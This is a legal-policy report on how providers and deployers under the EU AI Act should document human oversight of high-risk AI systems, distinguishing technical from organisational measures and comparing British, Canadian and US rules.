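# Human oversight in AI documentation: separating organisational measures from technical measures

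## What is the difference between an organisational and a technical oversight measure?

Human oversight is the supervision of an AI system in use by people who can understand, question, correct and stop it. Liao, Miller and Tintarev, who helped organise a research seminar on the subject at Dagstuhl in Germany, describe it as an added human layer of safety. They say the people on duty should notice malfunctions, or violations of fundamental rights such as discriminatory decisions, and step in. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems. These face the Act's strictest requirements because of their use or because of the product they are part of. The legal news service Mondaq gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. In July 2026 the EU postponed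 the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk as part of a regulated product, according to *Article 26* on the website AI Act Documents.

The Act splits the work between the provider and the deployer. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, the provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. For example, a company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer. The deployer chooses the overseers, the people to whom it assigns human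 oversight.

Providers describe oversight in two main documents. The technical documentation shows authorities and assessors how the system meets the legal requirements. The conformity assessment, which checks compliance before anyone sells or uses the system, requires this documentation. The instructions for use explain to the deployer how to use and oversee the system.

The legislators knew that oversight has limits. Under Article 14 of the Act, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly the residual risk that remains after other protective measures. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. In its guide to human oversight, the Spanish AI supervisory agency AESIA (2025) warns that people may trust an AI system's output even more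 than they would trust another person. The guide is not binding. AESIA wrote it to help companies until harmonised standards are ready. These are European standards that give those who follow them a presumption of compliance once the EU has cited the standards in its Official Journal.

### A practical test

Article 3 of the AI Act defines 68 terms but not "technical measure" or "organisational measure", so this report uses working definitions. A technical measure is an oversight function that the product itself performs or makes available. An organisational measure is an arrangement of people, authority, time, training or procedure that the product cannot bring about by itself. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers both types in a single sentence in AI Act Documents' text, which mentions operational constraints that the system cannot override and overseers with the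 competence, training and authority for their role.

An oversight measure is usually technical if it would still exist when the provider delivered the software to an organisation that had trained nobody, assigned nobody to oversee it and written no procedure. A measure that would not exist without such arrangements is usually organisational.

In one of AESIA's invented teaching cases, a public office uses software that proposes how much aid a family should receive, and an official has to validate each amount.

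A stop function is a technical measure because it works from the first day, whoever is using it. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interrupt the system through a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state, where it does no harm. A confidence display, which shows how certain the system's proposal is, is also a technical measure, because it appears beside the amount even if the official doesn't know what 0.7 means.

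The mandatory review screen is harder to classify. The software withholds the payment until somebody has opened the case and confirmed the amount, however poorly prepared the office is. But no product can make that person read the file first, and an official who clicks through every case without reading it still satisfies the screen. The measure is therefore technical, but despite its name it only blocks the payment, and the deployer has to make sure that someone reviews the case.

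Operator training is an organisational measure, even where the provider ships slides, videos and a practice version of the software, because the training takes place only when the office releases its staff to attend. Staffing levels are more clearly organisational, since a software update cannot add a second official. Staffing also determines whether anyone can act within the reaction time, the time between a sign of trouble and the moment when intervention no longer prevents harm.

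An escalation route is an organisational measure: it is the path by which a worried official gets a problem to somebody with the power to act. People are most likely to misclassify this example because the software may well have a button marked "escalate". The button is a technical measure, and in an unprepared office it sends a message to a mailbox that nobody reads.

Whether a measure is organisational or technical depends on what it consists of, not on whether it works, so a confidence display that every official ignores is still a technical measure.

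### Who puts the measure in place

Article 14(3) divides measures by who puts them in place, and readers often confuse this with the division just described. Point (a) covers built-in measures, which the provider identifies and, when technically feasible, builds into the system before sale or first use. Point (b) covers deployer-implemented measures, which the provider identifies before sale or first use and which are appropriate for the deployer to implement. The word "organisational" appears in neither point.

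Most of what a deployer does about oversight is organisational, so the mistake is easy to make. SAIG, on a web page about Article 14, describes point (b) as the organisational measures that the deployer must carry out where building something into the system is not possible. That seems wrong, first because Article 14(3) allows providers to use either type of measure or both, so point (b) is not a fallback. Second, deployers take technical measures too. Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's text of *Article 26* obliges them to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use the system in accordance with its instructions. AESIA comes closer when it reads Article 14(3) as an allocation of responsibility between provider and deployer.

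The two divisions are independent of each other, so together they give four cells, and each cell has something in it.

| | The provider puts it in place | The deployer puts it in place |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical measure** | A stop function; a confidence display; a screen that blocks an output until somebody confirms it | An alert threshold set for the local caseload; access rights that determine who can override an output |
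| **Organisational measure** | A support line staffed around the clock; courses taught by the provider's own staff | Operator training; a staffing level; an escalation route; an official's authority to reject an output |

The top left and bottom right cells hold what most people expect. The other two need some explanation.

The provider builds an alert, but the deployer picks its threshold because the deployer knows how many cases pass through its office and how many warnings its staff can deal with in a day. The practical test is awkward to apply strictly here, because an organisation that has made no arrangements has not picked a threshold either. The test should therefore be applied after somebody has saved the setting. From then on, the software raises the alert without further help, even if the office is empty. Similarly, managers make the organisational decision about who may override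 an output, and the software then blocks everyone else. A provider who assumes that the deployer's share is purely organisational may forget to mention such settings, and the deployer may then run the system for years on a default that suited a different organisation.

The provider's support line is organisational because it depends entirely on people to staff shifts and answer the phone. Yet on a literal reading it falls under neither point of Article 14(3), because the provider cannot build its own employees into the system and the deployer does not implement the line. A provider therefore probably cannot rely on the line alone as its oversight measure. It can, however, identify the deployer's half of the arrangement as a measure under point (b), specifying who calls, in what circumstances, and with what authority to act on the advice.

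The bottom right cell is also where the provider has the least control. The provider can identify the measures, but under Article 26(3) the deployer remains free to organise its own resources and activities when carrying them out.

### Where the phrase comes from

The pairing of "technical" with "organisational" comes from data protection law and is almost half a century older than the AI Act. Section 6 of West Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Gesetz zum Schutz vor Mißbrauch personenbezogener Daten bei der Datenverarbeitung* (1977), is headed "Technische und organisatorische Maßnahmen". It required anyone who processed personal data to take the technical and organisational measures necessary to carry out the Act. A measure counted as necessary only if the effort was in reasonable proportion to the intended protection.

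The scope of those words was disputed from the start. According to Pohle (2015), *Das Scheitern von Datenschutz by Design* ("The failure of data protection by design"), an early version of the bill covered only measures against misuse, such as unauthorised retrieval or deletion of data. Members of parliament then widened the section to every provision of the Act, so that it covered the design of organisations and procedures as well as security measures such as locks on the computer room. On Pohle's account, data protection commissioners, supervisory authorities and interested business circles narrowed it to data security again through provisional administrative rules, before the section came into force. He leaves open why they did so.

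The security reading appears in later European law. Article 17(1) of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, as reproduced by Better Regulation, required "appropriate technical and organizational measures" to protect personal data against destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive, uses the same words in Article 32, "Security of processing", and gives pseudonymisation and encryption as its first examples. Article 26(1) of the AI Act repeats the phrase almost word for word, but for a purpose that has little to do with security.

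Data protection lawyers have had little need to distinguish technical measures from organisational ones. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2019) cover both, and as the law firm Penningtons reports in *Data protection by design and by default*, a measure can be anything from an advanced technical solution to basic staff training. PANELFIT's guide for practitioners, *Related technical and organizational measures*, gives examples including employee training, internal contact points, process manuals and supervision, most of which would be accepted as organisational oversight measures today. Whoever processes the data must take both kinds of measure, so misclassifying one does little damage. Under the AI Act, however, one organisation writes the list and another may have to carry out part of it, so a misclassified measure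 can be left with nobody to carry it out.

### A three-layer alternative

In 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, a group of early-career scholars tried to sort the requirements of Article 14. They were taking part in a short virtual clinic that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center ran with the City of Helsinki, described in *A New Approach to Experiential Learning* (Berkman Klein Center, 2021). Their case was AI-HOKS, a planned system to identify vocational students who might need extra support. *Municipal Stakeholder Engagement Strategies for Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (De Castro e Silva, Ly and colleagues, 2021) borrows three layers (technical, socio-technical and governance) from an oversight framework by Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum. It then works through each of the five abilities that Article 14(4) requires overseers to have.

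The Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* includes a measure for stopping the system in every layer. In the technical layer, engineers should build the AI part as a separate module, so that staff can switch it off while teachers and students keep access to grades and course lists. In the socio-technical layer, teachers should learn where else to find the data and have a way to alert engineers and senior staff if they believe the system is causing widespread harm. In the governance layer, the overseer needs enough autonomy and power within the organisation to stop the system.

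Unlike a two-way split, this scheme lists training and daily practice separately from authority. The separation is useful because a school can train its teachers thoroughly and still leave them afraid to contradict the system, which a single heading for all organisational measures may hide.

However, the proposal does not sort measures strictly. Its governance layer includes counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for the system to reach a different result, although the software would normally have to generate them. Its technical layer includes making engineers aware of the system's purpose, which means briefing people. The practical test would classify the first as technical and the second as organisational. The proposal also came from three weeks' work on a draft of the law and has no legal standing. Its three layers are best used as a reminder that there is more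 than one kind of organisational measure.

### Cases that stay hard to classify

Some measures resist any scheme, mostly because their ordinary name covers both a function of the software and something that people do with it.

AESIA's "forced error" mode has both a technical and an organisational part. The provider builds the mode, which is available only in test environments and makes the system deliberately produce some wrong outputs. The deployer uses it to test whether its overseers catch them. In AESIA's example of a smart insulin pump, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the error, mark it and enter the correct dose. The mode is technical because it comes with the software. Unlike a stop function, however, it doesn't help an overseer during operation. Its value lies entirely in an exercise that the deployer has to schedule,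 run and evaluate, so a provider who lists the mode as a technical measure against automation bias leaves out the larger, organisational part.

The level of autonomy is harder to classify. AESIA distinguishes a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which a person validates each action before it takes effect, from a human-on-the-loop arrangement, in which the system acts and a person can reverse the action afterwards. It leaves the choice to the deployer and the mechanisms to the provider. If the aid software can run only with a human in the loop, the product requires the official to confirm each amount, and the confirmation is a built-in technical measure. If the software offers both arrangements and the office chooses human-in-the-loop, the safeguard rests on a management decision that a later manager can undo. The official sees the same screen in both cases, so watching the official at work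 would not reveal the difference.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14(5) forbids the deployer to act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. There is an exception in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. Recital 73 allows the system's logs to record the two confirmations automatically. A provider can build software that requires two logins, but the software cannot establish that two people looked at the picture or that either was competent to judge it, so the login requirement can be met without the human check that the rule requires.

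Finally, a public body that develops a system for its own use is both provider and deployer, so both columns of the table apply to it. The distinction between technical and organisational measures remains. For example, an office that has written its own stop function still has to decide who may use it.

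## What must a provider write down under the EU AI Act, and where?

A provider of a high-risk AI system must describe human oversight in both the technical documentation and the instructions for use. The technical documentation is read by authorities and by notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess the conformity of some systems. The provider must also document its quality management, and some deployers must assess how their use of the system would affect fundamental rights.

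| Document | Writer | Main reader | Content on human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider | Authorities and notified bodies | An assessment of the measures needed; the measures themselves; the user interface; the instructions for use |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | Deployer | The measures, including technical ones that help people interpret outputs |
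| Quality management documentation (Article 17) | Provider | Authorities and notified bodies | The provider's own procedures and responsibilities |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Certain deployers | Market surveillance authority | How the deployer carries out the measures |

Annex IV and Article 13 set the contents of the two main documents. Their exact wording requires a provider to document more than what it built. A provider could miss this on a quick reading, because the two texts use the phrase "technical measures" three times and never use the word "organisational".

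### The technical documentation

Article 11, reprinted in AESIA's guide 15 (2025), requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system is sold or first used, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, clearly enough for an authority or notified body to check. If the AI is part of a product covered by the EU product laws in Section A of Annex I, the provider prepares a single file for both sets of rules.

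The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation in nine points, three of which deal directly with human oversight. Point 1 covers the general description of the system, where the provider must include the instructions for use and a basic description of the user interface. (The interface is listed twice, under letters (g) and (h), apparently by a drafting error.) Because the documentation includes the instructions, an authority can compare what the provider told the deployer with what it told the assessor.

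Point 2(e) requires an "assessment of the human oversight measures needed in accordance with Article 14", including the technical measures that deployers need to interpret the system's outputs. Point 3 requires the provider to describe the measures themselves, as part of its account of how people monitor and control the system.

Points 2(e) and 3 both use the words "human oversight measures needed", so the difference between them is easy to miss. A list of features would satisfy point 3 but hardly point 2(e), which requires an assessment and therefore reasons. Suppose the provider of the aid software described earlier finds that the software's proposals are often too low for families with irregular incomes. Under point 2(e), the provider would explain why the official needs a warning in these cases, and why the warning would achieve little if the official had no time to read the family's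 papers. Under point 3, it would describe the warning it has built and the working arrangement it expects from the office.

Annex IV prescribes no method for the assessment, but Article 14(3) supplies the obvious criteria: oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its context of use. Considering the context of use will probably raise organisational matters. For example, a warning that is adequate in an office with forty cases a week may be useless in one with four thousand.

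Point 3 also covers the system's limitations, its accuracy for particular groups of people, and its foreseeable unintended outcomes. A reader of the file can therefore look for the measure meant to catch each foreseeable failure, and any failure without one needs an explanation.

Other points of the Annex affect oversight less directly. Under point 2(b), the provider records its main design choices, its assumptions about the people on whom the system will be used, and any trade-offs it made in meeting the requirements. AESIA adds that the provider should set out its assumptions about human supervision and how people interact with the system. For example, the provider might assume that the official has the family's file open while reading the proposal. Staff at the deployer cannot notice if this assumption is false unless it is written down.

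Point 2(g) of Annex IV covers test procedures, dated and signed test reports, and the metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with "other relevant requirements" in the same section of the Act, which includes Article 14. Point 2(g) is therefore a natural place for a provider to record the results of testing whether officials notice wrong proposals. An authority could reasonably ask a provider with no such results why it thought oversight was not a relevant requirement. But the meaning of "relevant" is open to some argument, and Annex IV does not expressly require a test with human overseers.

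### The instructions for use

*Article 13* requires instructions that are concise, complete, correct, clear and understandable to deployers. Under Article 13(3)(d), they must set out the oversight measures that Article 14 calls for, "including the technical measures" that help deployers interpret the outputs. The provider doesn't have to repeat the assessment from point 2(e) or its reasoning about rejected alternatives in the instructions, but it must include every measure that the deployer is to use or carry out.

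Article 13(3) also requires the instructions to include other information that overseers need. They must state the system's expected accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce it, and any foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may lead to risks. Where appropriate, they must also report how well the system performs for specific groups. They must describe what maintenance is needed and how often and, where relevant, the functions for collecting and interpreting logs. An official who knows that proposals are unreliable for the self-employed can check those cases more carefully, so a provider should put such facts near the description of the oversight measures that depend on them.

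For organisational measures, the instructions matter more than the technical documentation. Article 11 gives the deployer no right to read the technical file. Article 26(1) requires the deployer to use the system in accordance with the instructions, and Article 26(3) refers to the oversight measures "indicated by the provider". If the provider writes only in the technical file that two trained officials must be on duty, the authority will know this but the office that has to employ them will not.

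Because the deployer is an institution, AESIA wants the instructions to work "vertically", from the managers responsible for the deployment down to the operator. Managers need to know what staff and authority the system requires, while the operator needs to know how to override a proposal. Many software manuals are written only for operators, and a manual of that kind would leave out what managers need. AESIA also expects the instructions to describe the level of human supervision, how people should carry it out, and the mechanism for intervening or overriding a decision.

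### What follows from naming only technical measures

In all three places where Annex IV and Article 13 use the phrase "technical measures", it covers only measures that help the deployer interpret outputs, such as a confidence display or an explanation of a score. A stop function doesn't help the deployer interpret outputs, so the phrase doesn't cover it, although Article 14 requires one.

The best argument against reading the provisions as limited to the measures they name is that a provider could then leave the stop function out of the file, which the legislators cannot have intended. The word "including" introduces one part of a larger group, "the human oversight measures" under Article 14, which covers both built-in measures and those the deployer implements. A provider that has identified operator training as a measure for the deployer to implement therefore has to describe that training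 in both documents.

A provider cannot leave staffing and the overseers' powers entirely to the deployer if its own assessment depends on what people at the deployer do. If it tells the authority that an official will catch the remaining errors, for example, it cannot disregard that official's working conditions. But the Act does not oblige every provider to draw up a staffing plan for every customer. Article 26(2) makes the deployer choose the overseers, and Article 26(3) protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. Article 14(3) also allows a provider to rely on built-in measures alone if these are sufficient.

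The Act doesn't require the provider to sort its measures under the headings "technical" and "organisational" either. A file that described everything in one continuous account could comply. But Annex IV specifically mentions interpretation aids and no organisational measures, so a provider who turns its headings into a template will have a box for the confidence display and none for the escalation route. The provider should add a box for the escalation route. If it has concluded that a system needs no organisational measures beyond those that Article 26 imposes, it should record that conclusion and the reason, so that an assessor knows the measures weren't overlooked.

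Under Article 11(3), the Commission can amend the Annex IV template in light of technical progress. AESIA advises providers to set up a procedure for monitoring such changes.

### Quality management and the ten-year archive

Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system, a set of procedures for ensuring that it complies with the Act. In the version adopted in 2024, these are written policies, procedures and instructions, including an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. As AESIA explains, the conformity assessment draws on both this documentation and the technical documentation.

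A quality management system concerns the provider's own organisation, so it doesn't cover the deployer's organisational oversight measures. A provider may overlook this because almost everything in the system is organisational. The system can establish who at the software company approves a change to the override function, but not who at a public office may use the override. The provider's support line, discussed above as an unusual kind of organisational measure, belongs in both the quality management documentation, which covers how the company staffs it, and the instructions for use, which cover when and how the deployer should call.

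Article 18 requires the provider to keep certain documents available to national authorities until ten years after the system went on sale or into service. These are the technical documentation, the quality management documentation, the EU declaration of conformity and, where they exist, the notified body's decisions and the changes it approved. The provider must also keep the instructions for use, which Article 18 does not list, because Annex IV makes them part of the technical documentation. Each Member State decides how the documents stay available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes. In one of AESIA's teaching examples, a start-up deposits the access details for its backup archive with a notary for ten years.

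AESIA also advises providers to take "technical and organizational measures" to protect the archive against loss, corruption and unauthorised alteration. This is the older, data-security sense of the phrase.

Article 18 applies only to the provider and does not mention the deployer's training registers, duty rosters or escalation records. Eight years after a system went on sale, an investigator could therefore expect to learn which warning the provider built and what training it recommended, but might find no record of whether anyone attended that training. A provider can reduce this imbalance a little by recommending in the instructions that the deployer keep such records for as long as it uses the system.

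### What the deployer has to write down

Article 26(1) to (3) sets out the deployer's main duties on oversight, and none of the three paragraphs requires a document. Article 26(2), in the European Commission's text, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These four requirements are the closest thing in the Act to a list of organisational measures, and a provider can use them as a checklist for its instructions. The instructions can explain what an overseer of this particular system needs to know, what training would give them that knowledge, which decisions they must be able to take without asking a superior, and what help they need from colleagues or technicians.

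The training requirement has become more important since July 2026. The Act used to oblige providers and deployers to ensure that all staff who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026, recital 8) replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. A provider can therefore rely less on the deployer's staff having general knowledge of AI, and has more reason to specify the training that overseers of its system need.

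Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start to use a high-risk system. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 27*, the duty falls on public bodies and on private organisations that provide public services. It also falls on deployers of some systems in point 5 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as systems that assess creditworthiness. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. Article 27(1)(e), as adopted in 2024, requires the assessment to describe how the deployer implements the human oversight measures according to the instructions for use.

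That provision connects the deployer's document to the provider's. The public office with the aid software would go through the measures in the provider's instructions one by one and record who does what. If the instructions contain only screenshots of the override button, the office has little to describe and has to devise the organisational measures itself.

The European Commission is consulting on a draft questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment from 16 November 2026 to 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. An explanatory notice covers, among other things, how the deployer's duty relates to the provider's obligations. Once the questionnaire is final, deployers will have to use it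 and notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products in use, of the results. They must also update their answers when the facts change, for instance when they reassign the people who oversee the system.

Many deployers will never fill in this questionnaire. Article 27 generally does not cover a private company that ranks job applicants with a high-risk tool and provides no public service. Article 26(1) to (3) does not require the company to write down its oversight arrangements either, although a careful employer would do so to prove compliance. The provider's instructions may therefore be the only document that sets out the organisational measures for such a system.

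### How AESIA divides the work

AESIA published revised versions of its guides on 10 December 2025, and two of them deal with documenting oversight. Guide 15, on technical documentation, addresses only providers, while Guide 6, on human oversight, addresses both providers and deployers. This division shows how easily organisational measures can be left out of the documentation.

In its commentary on point 2(e), AESIA asks for a functional description of the technical measures and a detailed account of how the interface reports results. It also asks for the visual, sound or warning signals that help people interpret those results, and for the interface features that serve transparency. AESIA describes its treatment of oversight as "exclusively technical" because of the guide's scope. It makes clear that the other measures still apply and refers the reader to guide 6 for them.

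AESIA's summary of point 3 could nevertheless mislead a reader, because it reduces the point to a duty to document "technical measures of human oversight". The Annex refers to oversight measures in general, including technical ones. Oddly, the list that follows in guide 15 is broader than the summary. It includes a short leaflet for overseers on proper and improper uses, examples of cases in which the system tends to fail, advice on avoiding automation bias, and a link to a training video if the provider has made one. These are materials for training people. The list does not cover the number of overseers, their authority or the route for escalating a problem.

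AESIA's guide 6 ends with 32 items of documentation. It assigns 20 to the provider, 11 to the deployer and one to both.

| Group of items in guide 6 | Provider | Deployer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and development | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Human-machine interface | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forced error mode | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Human in or on the loop | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 1 |

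Eight of the deployer's eleven items are requirements documents, so the list covers less of the organisational side than its length suggests. In these documents, the deployer specifies what the system must do about eight subjects, including risk management, data, transparency and cybersecurity. The provider responds to each with a manual, then writes another on how the interface lets people monitor the same subject. This arrangement suits a public body that commissions its own software, but it works much less well for a small employer that buys a finished product and has no say in its design.

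The deployer's other three items are organisational: the governance model it applies while the system is in use, the level of autonomy it has chosen, and the procedure that goes with that level. AESIA expects the governance model to include a multidisciplinary structure, supervision procedures, risk management, and training plans with an evaluation of what people have learned. The shared item covers the rule that two people must confirm a biometric identification.

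In the body of guide 6, AESIA expects the provider to supply "governance guides" for the deployer to follow when the system is in use, but none of the 32 items on the list is such a guide. The provider's one governance document covers only the development of the system. A provider who works only from the list could produce all 20 of its documents and still not tell the deployer what authority an overseer needs. The provider can fix this by writing the missing guide and including it in the instructions for use.

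The two guides are also not fully consistent. Guide 6 puts its list under the heading "Technical documentation", although more than a third of the items are wholly or partly the deployer's work. In guide 15, AESIA insists that the deployer has no part in preparing that documentation. The sensible reading is that the deployer's 11 items are records for its own use, and that the provider's file should contain only what the provider knows and recommends. AESIA says the list "may help" to produce the minimum documentation, so a provider is free to depart from it.

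### When the duties apply

The duties described here are in the Act but do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The EU published it on 24 July 2026 and it entered into force three days later, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under Annex I, which are delays of 16 and 12 months according to the information page *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

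The European Parliament and Council cite, among the reasons for the change, late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment, which together had made compliance more burdensome than expected. For products under Section A of Annex I, the Commission may also limit particular requirements of the AI Act where the product law already gives equivalent protection. Makers of these products should therefore check closer to 2028 whether their documentation duties have changed.

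Waiting until the deadline would work especially poorly for oversight documentation, because the assessment under point 2(e) is supposed to explain choices the provider makes during design. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that the file is harder to compile once development is over. That seems especially true of organisational measures, because a provider who discovers late that its system needs two overseers may already have sold it to offices that have only one.

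Article 11(1) allows small and medium-sized enterprises to supply the Annex IV information in a simplified manner, on a form that the Commission has to establish and notified bodies must accept. The Future of Life Institute's text of the amended article extends this to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the small-business category. In December 2025, AESIA still described the form as forthcoming, and the amended article also refers to it in the future tense. A firm that chooses the simplified option must use the official form, so it should check that the Commission has issued one before planning around it. The simplified option covers only the technical documentation. Under Article 13, a start-up must still give its customers the same complete account of oversight measures as a large company does.

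### Missing guidelines and a draft standard

The European Commission has so far given more help with which systems are high-risk than with what their providers must write. It released draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only classification, and the Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers. These further guidelines do not appear to have been issued by early December 2026.

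According to the summary of the classification draft in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk, because it changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use. A provider therefore cannot avoid the documentation duties by adding a human reviewer, and must document the reviewer too.

Standards may eventually supply the detail that the Act lacks. At the Commission's request, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that show providers how to comply. In May 2026, Data Protection Report listed three that were open for public comment, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. None was about human oversight, and most of the other standards were still in preparation.

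A draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, followed in the summer. AESIA's December 2025 guide had referred to a single planned standard, prEN 18229-1, covering logging, transparency and human oversight, so the committee has evidently since given oversight its own part. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the announcement of the draft by the German standards body DIN, gives 7 August 2026 as the publication date and 7 October 2026 as the end of the public enquiry, during which anyone may comment.

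In the table of contents that DIN has published, Clause 6 of the draft, "Documentation", takes up about two pages and has two subclauses, 6.1 on instructions for use and 6.2 on technical documentation. The draft thus separates the document for deployers from the one for authorities, as the Act does. A subclause outside Clause 6 covers the conditions and documentation for measures that deployers implement. None of the headings contains the word "organisational". The draft sorts measures mainly by how overseers intervene and by who implements them, so a provider who wants to separate technical from organisational measures will probably have to add that division itself.

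Following the draft prEN 18229-3 does not give a provider a presumption of compliance, because the draft is not yet a harmonised standard. Point 7 of Annex IV requires a provider that has applied no harmonised standard to describe in detail how it meets the requirements, and to list any other standards or specifications it has used. A provider that follows the draft early can list it, with the version and date, but must still explain its oversight measures in full.

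## Do other rules and standards ask for the same separation?

The other rules and standards compared here do not use "technical" and "organisational" as the two headings for oversight, but some separate people from software in other ways. The AI Act is also unusual in making the provider describe arrangements that somebody else will carry out. In the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States, the comparable rules apply to public bodies, and the body that uses the system writes the documentation. South Korea's law puts the duty on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. Under voluntary standards, whichever organisation adopts the standard writes the documentation.

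### The British template

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a British government template that public bodies use to publish how they use algorithmic tools. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. According to the guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), each record has a short summary for general readers and a longer second tier for readers such as journalists and civil society organisations. In the second tier, section 2.3 covers the decision-making process and section 2.4 covers the technical specification and the data.

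Section 2.3 has six fields, where the public body explains how the tool fits into its process, what information the tool gives the decision-maker, how often staff use it, what people decide and review, what training they need, and how anyone affected can appeal. Section 2.4 covers architecture, models, performance and datasets.

The guidance's invented example shows that this is not quite the separation between organisational and technical measures. A council uses software to recommend secondary school places. The software explains each allocation to the case officer and maps the homes of successful and unsuccessful applicants so that the officer can check the distances. Officers can override a recommendation. By the practical test, the explanation, the map and the override are all technical measures, yet the council describes them in section 2.3, beside its manual review and its training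 for officers. Section 2.4 touches on oversight only where the council lists written explanations among the model's outputs and where it reports that it counts overridden decisions and successful appeals.

The template therefore separates what people do with a tool from how engineers built it, and an oversight function such as an override belongs to both. An earlier version, the 2021 *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, put the fields for provided information, human decisions and required training in a category called "Oversight", which at least made their purpose clear to the writer.

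*Teaching Funding Allocations* shows how much detail the fields produce in practice. This record covers a tool that the Office for Students, which regulates higher education in England, uses to calculate funding for about 350 institutions. According to the field on human decisions, a person chooses when to freeze the student data, checks the inputs, confirms that the results are as expected and approves them. The Director for Fair Access and Participation makes the final decisions. Staff learn how the algorithm works and what outputs to expect before they use it. The record states who decides and after what checks, but not how many people do the checking or how much time they have, and no field calls for either. The regulator's power to recalculate or reclaim money after a mistake appears elsewhere, under risks. The field on appeals opens with a history of the funding method, copied word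 for word from an earlier field.

The government made the template mandatory for central government in 2024, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Version 4, released in May 2025, has clearer prompts and suits bought-in tools better. The rule comes from a government policy, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), and the sanctions are mild. Departments seeking approval for certain spending must explain how they are meeting the commitment, but answering "no" does not lead to automatic rejection, according to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025). Even so, *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, counts 125 published records, up from the Government Digital Service's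 count of 59 in May 2025.

The template puts no duty on the supplier. If the department needs information from the supplier, the guidance advises asking for it and, if the supplier is reluctant, going through the questions together. Under the AI Act, the provider would have to describe the oversight measures without being asked.

### When a person reviews the output

Canada's federal government bases its oversight requirements on how much harm a decision could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before producing a system and to publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The score depends on factors such as people's rights, health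 and economic interests, and how easily the department could reverse a decision. Appendix C of the directive lists the measures for each level.

Human involvement is one of the requirements that increase with the level. In the 2023 version of the directive, a system could decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person had to make the final decision at the two upper levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists employee training among the baseline duties, which apply at every level, so a department must train its staff even if it fully automates a minor decision. The level determines how much oversight a system needs, but not how that oversight is divided between technical and organisational measures.

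In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 sets minimum practices for federal agencies using "high-impact" AI. Two of them concern oversight directly. Section 4(b)(iv) requires periodic operator training specific to the system and how the agency uses it. Section 4(b)(v) puts organisational and technical measures in a single item, requiring agencies to ensure suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability and, "when practicable", an appropriate fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.

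That item requires the human part, but requires the fail-safe only under certain conditions. A footnote covers the reverse case, where a safety mechanism must act too quickly for anyone to approve the action first. The agency can let the mechanism act alone, but must still determine who oversees it and who is accountable.

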